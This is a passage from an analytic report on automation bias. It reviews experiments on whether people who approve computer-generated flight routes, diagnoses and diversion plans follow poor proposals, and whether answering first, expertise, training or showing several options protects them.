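One possible remedy for approvers who accept every plan is to have them work out their own plan before they see the computer's. This person-first order helps only if the harm comes from seeing the proposal early. If a poor proposal misleads people whenever they see it, planning first takes time without protecting them.

The three views of the flight-planning results lead to different expectations about whether order matters. If seeing a plan first narrows the planner's thinking, order should matter a great deal. If the problem is the aid's model of the world, the aid will suggest the poor route either way, and order matters only if it affects how well the person checks that route. If following a good aid is usually reasonable, having the person plan first could do harm, because people who have made up their minds may ignore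 good advice.

The flight-planning study can't show which of these views is right, because the three designs Layton and colleagues compared differed in both "the timing and degree of assistance". No group had to draw a complete route before seeing the computer's.

### What each order can show

An experiment needs three groups to separate timing from availability. One group works alone, one sees the machine's proposal from the start, and one sees the same proposal after committing to an answer. Take only the problems where the machine is wrong. Let a be the share of people who get the right answer working alone, b the share who get it when they commit first, and c the share who get it when they see the proposal from the start. The total harm splits into two parts:

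a − c = (a − b) + (b − c).

The first bracket is the harm a poor proposal does even to people who have already committed to a plan. The second is the extra harm of seeing the proposal before planning. An experiment with only two of the groups can't measure both.

Machine-first experiments can show the proposal before the evidence or, like the testbed's automatic version, show both at once. Comparing either design's results with those of a group working alone measures the proposal's total harm or benefit. But when the proposal and evidence appear together, each person decides which to look at first.

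In person-first experiments, each participant answers before and after seeing the machine's proposal, so researchers can see what the proposal changed. They can also use the first answers in place of a separate group working alone, but the substitute is imperfect. People who know that help is coming may try less hard the first time, and people who have written down an answer may then defend it.

Letting people ask for the proposal comes closest to how they use ordinary software, but it is the weakest test of timing. People who ask early may be less sure of themselves, or have a harder problem, than people who never ask.

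Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from person-first experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a participant makes a prediction, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. Yaniv's finding that people underweight advice comes from these experiments. But the pilots who took the computer's poor route had mostly seen it before drawing one of their own. So part of the apparent conflict between findings that people trust machines too much and findings that they trust them too little may come from whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own judgment.

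### Experiments that change the order

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and marked those rated 60% or higher with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

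The radiologists who saw everything at once agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first, a small but statistically significant difference. On findings that the AI had flagged, agreement was 71% and 65%, respectively.

The triangles allow a more direct estimate of the AI's influence. A finding that the AI rated at 58% should look much like one it rated at 62%, but only the second carried a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start, the share who reported a finding jumped from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so nearly all of its 15-point rise must come from the X-rays. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

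The effect on accuracy was much less clear. Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's answers at once and 90% when they saw them later. But only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). We would expect this pattern if early advice sways people whether or not it is right, but the four-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

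The study shows fairly clearly that having the AI available had little effect on radiologists who had already answered. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. Nearly all of the AI's influence, good and bad, depended on radiologists seeing its output before they answered. Seeing it early also made less difference for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists accepted 67% of the AI's flags for those findings when they saw them at once and 65% when they saw them later, compared with 76% and 65% for other findings. The researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results.

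Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included a group without AI, so the full calculation is possible with their results. They analysed data from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

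When the AI was wrong, 49% of the people working alone found the right ingredient. Only 8% did if they saw the suggestion at once, and 27% did in the three designs that held it back. Putting these into the formula gives

49 − 8 = (49 − 27) + (27 − 8), or 41 = 22 + 19.

Delaying the suggestion removed a little less than half of the harm, so both its timing and its availability mattered in this task.

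The 27% figure pools three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having the person go first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, so committing to an answer first may not have been what helped. Perhaps people only needed time alone with the problem, even as little as half a minute.

Experiments on predicting risk have found smaller effects. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied online workers who received an algorithm's risk assessments. According to Fogliato and colleagues, making participants record their own prediction first improved performance only marginally. In a similar experiment published in 2021, Fogliato and two other colleagues detected no anchoring and no difference in performance between the orders. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), an online experiment with 312 recruits,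 offers weak evidence that order affects number estimates. Seeing a number before the relevant information shifted people's estimates towards it more than seeing it afterwards, though the paper reports a smaller effect size than its averages imply.

Other work shows that having AI advice can do a lot of harm, but not whether the harm depends on when the advice arrives. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, in an experiment with more than 800 participants. With advice, the share of correct answers fell by 17 percentage points, or by 11 when participants had something at stake, so a lot of the advice must have been wrong. The share of questions on which people withheld judgment fell by 30 points. An approver who says "I don't know" may ask a colleague, so this drop could matter as much as the wrong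 answers.

### Doctors with a strong AI

The clearest recent comparison of the two orders found neither better on average. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. A version of GPT-4 with special instructions worked on the same cases. Twenty-seven doctors could use its analysis from the outset. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system and decided whether to revise them.

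Doctors who started with the AI scored 85%. Those who consulted it afterwards scored 75% before seeing its analysis and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders has a confidence interval from about −2 to 8, and the trial had only enough doctors to detect a difference of about ten points. It therefore rules out a large advantage for person-first order in cases like these, but leaves open whether the order matters.

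The two orders did differ on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the task most like planning. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on these two combined, with an interval from about 1 to 16. That counts against any general rule that people should plan first, but it is also what one would expect when the adviser is better than the person. The trial compared average scores, so it can't show how either group handled the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones that matter for an approver.

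In both groups, the doctors could also see the AI's critique of their answers and discuss the case with it. The two orders therefore differed less than they would for a pilot who sees a finished route either at once or only after drawing his own.

### What committing first costs

People generally take longer when they work alone first, though not always. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists spent about three minutes per image whether or not they worked alone first. Everett and colleagues measured 688 seconds per case for doctors who answered first and 631 for those who saw the machine's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. When they excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

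Holding back the machine's suggestion also means that people benefit less from it when it is right. In the meal experiment, people did about equally well overall whether they saw the AI's suggestion at once (56%) or had to wait or answer first (57%). Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, those totals imply that about 72% of people found the right ingredient on these meals if they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% if they had to wait or answer first. Holding the suggestion back therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest.

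Whether that exchange pays depends on the costs. Person-first order is worth having if

q × g × C > (1 − q) × l × c + t,

where q is the share of poor proposals, g the gain in avoiding them, C the cost of a poor plan, l the loss when the proposal is good, c the cost of a merely inefficient plan, and t the cost of the extra time. With g at 0.19 and l at 0.05, as in the meal experiment, and with the $25,000 and $500 used earlier for a poor and an inefficient route, an aid that is wrong once in a hundred flights gives a gain of $47.50 and a loss of about $25. That leaves about $23 for the planner's time, or some twenty minutes at $70 an hour. The pilots took about that long over each problem, so the two sides would roughly balance. Nobody should take the gain from pictures of meals as the gain over Texas, but the example shows that a person-first rule can easily cost more than it saves.

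People may also cling to their first answer, as the radiologists did. This was partly justified, since nearly half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Other groups have been more willing to change. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes five junior specialists who made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, but sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had already made a forecast gave an AI's advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65, although the paper's other way of averaging, which counts each participant equally, puts the weight on one of the two AI sources at only 0.41. So committing to an answer first doesn't reliably make people ignore the machine or protect them from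 its mistakes.

Another problem arises if the machine sees the person's answer first. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list. They all appeared in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first and 3% of those where the AI did. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answer, but its lists were still biased towards it. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. Software that computes its route before it receives the pilot's avoids this problem. The 3% figure also suggests that doctors who saw the AI's list first did not simply copy it.

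Finally, people dislike the extra step. The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, although that gap could be chance. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An airline that requires its dispatchers to plan first should expect them to look for ways around it, such as sketching any route just to see the computer's.

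*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a design that keeps the person's first answer without making them weigh advice. The person and the AI decide separately, and a second person settles their disagreements. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right on 56% of cases and exactly one is right on 38%. A person who changes their answer in only 5% of disagreements, as the radiologists did, would be right about 70.5% of the time, barely better than without the AI. Accepting every suggestion would give 80%. With a second person who is right on 70% of the disputed cases, the total is 56 + 0.7 × 38, or about 83%. The design requires paying a second person to review 38% of cases, and its advantage shrinks if the first person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases.

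When the person answers first, the machine can also show its advice selectively. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted the risk that defendants posed, and a rule then determined whether they saw an algorithm's prediction. A planning aid could similarly compare the pilot's finished route with its own and interrupt only when its own is much better.

### From single judgments to plans

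Except for those on doctors' next steps and the two-part choice about meals, these experiments test single judgments. A radiologist, for example, decides whether or not a finding is present on an X-ray, and the image is the same whether he decides before or after seeing the machine's answer. Plans differ from single judgments in some ways that should make the order matter more and others that should make it matter less.

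Planners can notice things by building a route that they would not notice by looking at a finished one, as the sketchers did with the risky leg near Dupree. Committing first would have made every pilot choose that leg, so experiments on single judgments probably understate how much it helps for the person to plan first. The benefit depends on committing to the whole plan, and not just to a direction, as C3 did.

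Committing first also takes more work when the task is planning. A radiologist commits by pressing a button for each finding, but a pilot has to do most of the planning that the aid was supposed to save. Someone who has spent twenty minutes on a route may also be more reluctant to give it up than someone who has ticked a box, although the people who changed their minds in these experiments had usually put in only a few minutes.

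Disagreement also means less in planning than in diagnosis. When a radiologist and an AI give different answers about a finding, one of them is wrong. Two planners will almost always produce different routes, so a difference alone doesn't show that either route is wrong. An approver would have to compare broad choices, such as whether to go north or south, or find the particular leg where the plans differ and ask why.

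As a compromise, the pilot could write down a few criteria instead of a full plan before the computer's route appears, such as how close to a severe storm he is willing to fly and what would make him reject a route. This takes a minute and gives him a standard that doesn't come from the proposal. Over Texas, it could have prompted pilots to weigh the gap between the two storms as well as the turbulence. It might fail if pilots write down the usual minimum and then decide that the proposed route is an exception.

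The evidence doesn't yet settle how order affects medical planning. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial published in 2025 found that doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. The trial supports giving planners access to a strong system, but it doesn't show when they should see its proposal.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could run the flight-planning problems again with four groups of planners, the same routes and the same displays:

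- planners who work alone
- planners who see the computer's route together with the problem
- planners who draw a complete route, then see the computer's and may switch
- planners who study the weather for as long as the third group spends drawing, without committing to anything, and then see the computer's route.

Most of the computer's routes would be sound and a few would be poor. If the third and fourth groups do equally well on the poor ones, time alone with the problem protects people, and an airline could use a delay instead of a full plan. If only the third group does well, building the plan protects them. If all three groups that see the poor route choose it about equally often, and more often than those who work alone, having the route available causes the harm, and changing the order won't remove it.

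The researchers should record the results for the sound routes just as carefully, since a group can avoid every poor route by ignoring the computer. They should also keep the third group's first routes, to see who switched from a safe plan to a poor one and who had already planned to fly between the storms.

The most likely outcome is a mixture, which is also the hardest to detect. Suppose that 10% of planners choose the poor route when they work alone, 25% when they commit to a plan before seeing the machine's, and 40% when they see the machine's plan from the start. If each planner met only one poor route, the researchers would need about 150 planners in each group, or 600 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between the last two rates.

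## Do the findings hold in other tasks, and does expertise protect?

Four pilots out of ten took one poor route over Texas. That result is easier to believe if people in other settings also follow wrong advice from machines. Several research groups have tested this by deliberately having an aid give faulty advice. Participants had to notice a fault or work out its cause in most of these experiments, and had to choose a plan in only a few.

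The two kinds of task differ in what a person can check. If a message reports an engine fire but every engine gauge is normal, the gauges are strong evidence against it. The pilots over Texas had no instrument to show them how far to trust the forecast. Experiments on detection and diagnosis mostly test whether people use decisive evidence when they have it, so their results could understate how hard it is to catch a bad plan.

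### Noticing events and obeying prompts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared 80 students on a simple flight task, half of whom had help from a computer monitor. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. The monitor signaled these events and gave instructions for responding. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

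The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on six others. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the monitor also obeyed 65% of the false instructions. Aviation Today reported these figures correctly, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives matching figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Nearly a quarter of the students with the monitor obeyed all six false instructions, and only one obeyed none.

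The students did not overrate the monitor. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The paper's abstract states that people without the monitor outperformed those with it. This is true of the events that the monitor got wrong, but not of the task as a whole. Students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and the others to 83.7. The monitor's users gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed, which is a gain of 13 percentage points and a loss of 52. If all errors cost the same, the monitor is worth having as long as

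(1 − q) × 0.13 > q × 0.52,

where q is the share of events it gets wrong. That gives a limit of about 20%, and the actual share was 12%. But if the errors it causes cost twice as much as the ones it prevents, the limit falls to about 11% and the monitor no longer pays.

### Working out what went wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 56 engineering students a harder task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In one session of four and a half hours, the students learned to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and to identify nine kinds of fault. Forty-two of them then worked with an aid that named the cause of each fault. The aid was right eighteen times in a row before it gave a wrong diagnosis.

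Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it identified the fault correctly. This difference is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.02). Some versions of the aid only named the cause, and others also listed the repairs or carried them out, but this made no detectable difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

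Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 students who accepted it had checked everything, and four of those five could not report correctly what they had seen. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

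In the Texas problem, all ten pilots in the automatic group opened the radar display, but opening a display is weak evidence that a person took in what was on it.

### Pilots and false messages

Professional pilots have gone along with false messages too. In *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights that included automation failures. Aviation Today describes trials, apparently the same ones, in which the cockpit computer gave a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards they said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

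Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. That casts some doubt on any account a pilot later gives of a decision, including the debriefings after the Texas problem.

Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, describes another experiment, in which twelve US Army helicopter pilots dealt with fourteen emergencies in a full-motion simulator with an extra display that named each failure. In the last emergency, one engine was losing power and the other was keeping the helicopter in the air. The display showed an instruction to shut down the good engine, which would be fatal in a real flight.

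Four pilots followed the display's instruction without checking the other instruments, and crashed. Three more began to follow it. Two of these realised the mistake, and the third landed after saying that he "could not resolve the conflict." The other five ignored the display and handled the failure correctly. All twelve had correctly handled a similar failure earlier in the session.

A quick check would have misled the pilots, because one engine's speed was low, which fit the message. They had to compare the torque of the two engines to see that the message was false. The turbulence check over Texas had the same weakness.

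Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that identified the icing condition, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, especially those whose display gave commands. According to Manzey and colleagues, this happened mainly because pilots followed the advice even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it.

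### Choosing among plans

The icing experiment lies between diagnosis and planning, since the pilots had to choose a response as well as recognise the problem. A 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, is closer to planning. Participants made decisions in a simulated command-and-control task, with aids that either supplied information or recommended what to do. When the recommendations were wrong, participants decided less accurately than people without an aid. Accuracy dropped most when the aid named a single best option, as the flight-planning testbed did when it showed one route.

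The study most similar to the flight-planning study tested an emergency planner that Pritchett built with T. L. Chen. A plan was a list of actions, such as "turn to heading 300" or "descend to 8,000 feet", and the program simulated the rest of the flight to show their results. One version could only check a plan that the pilot had entered. The other came with a plan already loaded, which the pilot could accept, change or delete. Twelve airline pilots flew six emergencies, two with each version and two with paper charts alone.

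In a seventh emergency, damage to the aircraft made it harder to turn left, but the planner's model had the directions reversed. Only eight pilots had the planner, and four of them followed its path. Three of those four overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, compared with two of the eight pilots who did not follow it. The overshoots added about three minutes on average.

This is the kind of brittleness that Smith and colleagues described, with pilots flying a plan from a model that did not fit the aircraft. But the data don't show that the planner caused the overshoots. The sample is small (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.22), and the pilots chose whether to follow the planner, so the four who did may have differed from the rest.

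On the six ordinary emergencies, pilots who had the version that only checked their plan took longer to land and reported a higher workload during planning than those with paper charts or the pre-loaded plan. This adds to the evidence that having the person plan first has drawbacks.

Watts, Christmann and colleagues (2012), in *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, obtained better results with an aid that ranked possible landing sites for airline pilots in an emergency. Being able to sort the list improved the choice of site in most of the cases. However, the aid's scores came from an expert's opinion, and the researchers judged the pilots' choices against a single expert's ranking, so a pilot who simply followed the aid would tend to score well.

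### Which results have been repeated

The table shows how many people went along with the machine in the experiments that report counts or rates.

| Experiment | Participants | What the machine got wrong | Went along with it | Made the error without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | did not announce an event | 41% of events | 3% |
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | gave a false instruction | 65% of instructions | no comparison |
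| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 students | named the wrong cause | 18 of 42 | 1 of 14 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 students | named the wrong cause | 11 of 88 | no comparison |
| Pritchett, helicopter | 12 Army pilots | told them to shut down the good engine | 4 of 12 | no comparison |
| Pritchett, emergency planner | 12 airline pilots | planned for the wrong damage | 4 of 8 | no comparison |
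| Layton and colleagues, Texas problem | 30 airline pilots | proposed a poor route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

It is well established that some people follow wrong advice about faults. Skitka's group ran a second experiment on the same simulator with 144 students, and those given the same kind of training as in the first experiment obeyed 64% of the false instructions, almost exactly the earlier rate. Manzey's group has repeated its result several times on versions of one simulated task, but the rate varies widely. In one of the group's earlier studies, 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and in another 75% did. The rate of four in ten over Texas is therefore ordinary, but it is not a good basis for predicting the rate with another planning aid.

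The evidence on whole plans is much thinner. The finding that a faulty plan misleads people comes from the Texas storm and one damaged aircraft. The engine-fire result and the helicopter crashes each come from a single experiment, and neither experiment included pilots who faced the same failure without the misleading message. Four of the twelve helicopter pilots crashed, but with so few pilots the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

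### Does expertise protect?

Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between flying experience and performance among their thirty pilots. With that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. Nearly all the pilots were also very experienced, which makes it hard to tell how inexperience would affect performance.

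The helicopter pilots' experience varied more, from 440 to 6,800 flying hours. Pritchett reports that experience was spread evenly across those who followed the false instruction, those who began to follow it and those who ignored it. The sample was only twelve pilots, but the result agrees with the others, as does the behaviour of the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine.

The life-support experiment suggests why skill may not be enough. Nearly all the students working alone found the fault, so those who accepted the wrong diagnosis presumably could have found it too. A skilled person is more likely to work out the right answer, but may not try after seeing the machine's proposal. If that is right, expertise protects people only when something prompts them to use it.

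Familiarity with the problem may provide such a prompt. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice was especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar. This is better evidence than a comparison between veterans and beginners, because each pilot faced both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The finding is discouraging for planning aids, because the cases these aids handle badly are often unusual ones.

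More recent medical studies suggest that experience gives partial protection. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported on 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The most experienced group, which had only five people, was much harder to mislead, but wrong suggestions still led them to misrate more than a third of the images they would normally be expected to get right.

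Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed about 73% correctly on their own and about 11 percentage points fewer when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. The study is large enough to establish that wrong advice makes qualified people less accurate. The drop is much smaller than the one among the radiologists, perhaps partly because Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the AI's advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones.

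Both studies concern diagnosis. For planners, the best evidence on expertise still comes from the pilots, whose experience was measured in flying hours. That may be the wrong measure, because a pilot can fly thousands of hours without often replanning a route around scattered storms, and may never have seen how a planning program fails.

### Hurry, workload and a second pair of eyes

Watts and colleagues argue from earlier research that stress can lead pilots to fix on one solution, look at less information or rush through what they look at. Any of these would make a poor proposal more dangerous. But hurry also spoils the plans people make themselves. In the 72 ordinary emergency flights with Pritchett and Chen's planner and charts, pilots missed the approach six times. Four of those pilots missed it because they descended too fast in emergencies such as smoke or a cargo fire, and none of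 the four was following a plan in the planner. An aid may therefore be most useful, and its mistakes hardest to catch, when time is short. These results don't show which effect is larger.

Users choose some of the haste themselves. In the life-support task, students whose aid would carry out the repair took about 21 seconds to accept a diagnosis, and students who had to do the repair themselves took about 28. The first group also skipped more of the checks for the most complicated faults, where checking meant intervening in the system as well as reading it. Both groups had the same diagnoses to check. The quicker group had less work to do after accepting one, but it spent none of the time it saved on checking.

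Across the three groups, students made about 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complicated, which fits the earlier calculation of a check's value.

Bernd Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite in 2002 on an earlier version of this task. Their most automated aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the user vetoed it, and the people who had it spent longer checking. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the fixed interval was the reason, since users could not finish faster by pressing a button sooner. A compulsory pause before approval might therefore lead people to check more, but strong practice effects make the comparison less reliable.

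Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's second experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other watched the instruments and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the single students and obeyed as many false instructions. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a related simulator study with crews of two pilots, but that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

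These pairs shared one screen and one monitor. A dispatcher or controller who sees different information may be a better second check than someone who sees the same message at the same moment.

### Having seen the aid fail

The strongest protection in these experiments came from having seen the aid fail. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues showed 44 of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. When the aid failed again at the end, two of those 44 accepted the error, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 0.03 by their test and about 0.05 by Fisher's stricter test. Their group had reported a similar effect earlier, which makes the result more credible than the p-value alone would.

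The students who saw the early failure also made more of the necessary checks for the rest of the session, 97% compared with 92% among the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply and recovered slowly, and after fifteen correct diagnoses it was still lower than the other students'. Whether the aid gave five or twenty correct diagnoses before its final error had no detectable effect on how many students accepted that error. This weakens the idea that people steadily become less careful over a long run of good advice, though twenty diagnoses is a short run compared with a year of daily use.

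Telling people about the problem helps less. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them obeyed 43% of the false instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not reliably help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message.

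Making pilots accountable for their performance didn't help in Mosier and colleagues' study either. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers hadn't caused that feeling, and it may be more common among careful pilots.

Seeing an aid fail early helps when people then know what to check. The life-support students already knew which readings identified each fault, so learning that the aid could be wrong was enough to make them check those readings again. A dispatcher who sees a planning aid route an aircraft too close to a storm learns to check the distance to storms, but that may not help when the aid's next mistake is about wind or fuel. An airline could show new dispatchers several kinds of bad route during training, but it would need to find out how long the lesson lasts, because the students in Manzey and colleagues'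 experiment worked with the aid for at most two hours after its first mistake.

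## Can the way a plan is presented prevent the harm?

Showing dispatchers bad routes in training changes the person who approves the plan. Designers can also change what the aid displays, as Layton and colleagues recommended after their experiment. They suggested that the computer work out the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, and let the pilot choose. They also suggested alerts about developing dangers, tools for testing "what if" questions, and a map on which pilots could hide every airway with more than light turbulence. Over Texas, that map might have hidden the end of the safer western route, where A9 found moderate turbulence.

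They hoped that pilots who had to choose among several routes would look at the weather near each one and ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. They called this speculation, and their caution that pilots may fixate on the routes on the screen also applies when several are shown.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A remedy may improve people's judgment of plans, or it may only make them more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, separates the two. It assumes that approvers form an imperfect impression of each plan's quality and accept the plans that fall above some cut-off. Their ability to tell good plans from bad is

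d′ = z(share of sound plans accepted) − z(share of poor plans accepted),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If approvers accept 90% of sound plans and 40% of poor ones, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53. Suppose they become warier and accept only 20% of the poor plans. If d′ stays the same, they will accept only 76% of the sound ones. A remedy that halves the acceptance of poor plans has therefore improved their judgment only if they still accept more than 76% of the sound ones.

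Wariness alone may still be worthwhile if poor plans are costly enough.

### Several plans instead of one

If the computer had offered both an eastern and a western route over Texas, neither would have been the default. That might have helped, but a pilot who compared the two on turbulence would still have picked the eastern one.

To show the best route of each kind, the program would also have had to relax its limits on turbulence and precipitation on one side of the storms and make that clear to the pilot.

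Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a list of options on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots had to decide where to divert in three simulated emergencies, with a tablet beside the simulator listing nearby airports. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the tablet software. The first showed only the table of airports. The second ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third made no recommendations but coloured possible problems yellow or red, both in normal flight and in the emergency. The fourth showed the coloured hints in normal flight and added recommendations when the emergency began.

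The last emergency was a brittle case. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software first recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg would also be heading there, and the software took no account of traffic. Four other pilots who discussed the scenario before the experiment raised this problem without prompting. If a pilot in the experiment asked about traffic, the researchers told him that Hanover was running out of capacity.

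| Version, with eight pilots each | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hints only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The difference between six pilots and one is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04, or 0.02 in the one-sided version that Zhang and colleagues used). It also strengthens the result from Texas. If neither computer had affected the pilots, differences this large across the two experiments combined would occur about once in 90 times. The two experiments together are good evidence that a poor recommendation can mislead professional pilots who are choosing a plan.

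Offering up to three options did not prevent the harm. Düsseldorf, which the researchers considered acceptable, was third on the list, but only one of the eight pilots with recommendations chose it. Berlin was not on the list because its weather was slightly worse. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table went there, but none of those with recommendations did. This looks very much like the fixation that Layton and colleagues warned about. The plain table was not neutral either, since it listed airports by flying time and some pilots chose Berlin because it was closer.

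Keeping pilots from thinking about traffic was only part of how the recommendations worked. Of the pilots with the plain table, five avoided Hanover because of traffic, but two avoided it without mentioning traffic, because they preferred Berlin anyway. Those two made a safe choice partly by luck. Pilots who were recommended Hanover lost that luck because they had a reason to consider Hanover first.

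Showing a list of options instead of a single proposal prevents an error only when the list includes a sound alternative and the person chooses it. If half of the poor proposals come with a sound alternative, and 40% of the people whom a single proposal would have misled choose that alternative when it is offered, the list prevents one error in five (0.5 × 0.4). When one model produces all the options, sound alternatives may be rarest in brittle cases, because the same omission can spoil every plan on the list.

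*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) illustrates the problem. Participants who saw an explanation comparing a simulated AI's recommendation with another option followed wrong recommendations about as often as those who saw an explanation of the recommendation alone. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the other option was even worse, so considering it could only make the recommendation look better. The result doesn't count against showing a good alternative, such as the western route over Texas.

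### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation might help by making a proposal easier to check. This follows from a theory by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises. Based on five studies, they argue that people choose whether to over-rely on an AI by weighing the effort of using an explanation to verify it against the benefit. In the earlier inequality for the value of a check, a good explanation lowers k. An explanation that takes as long to check as the proposal itself saves no time.

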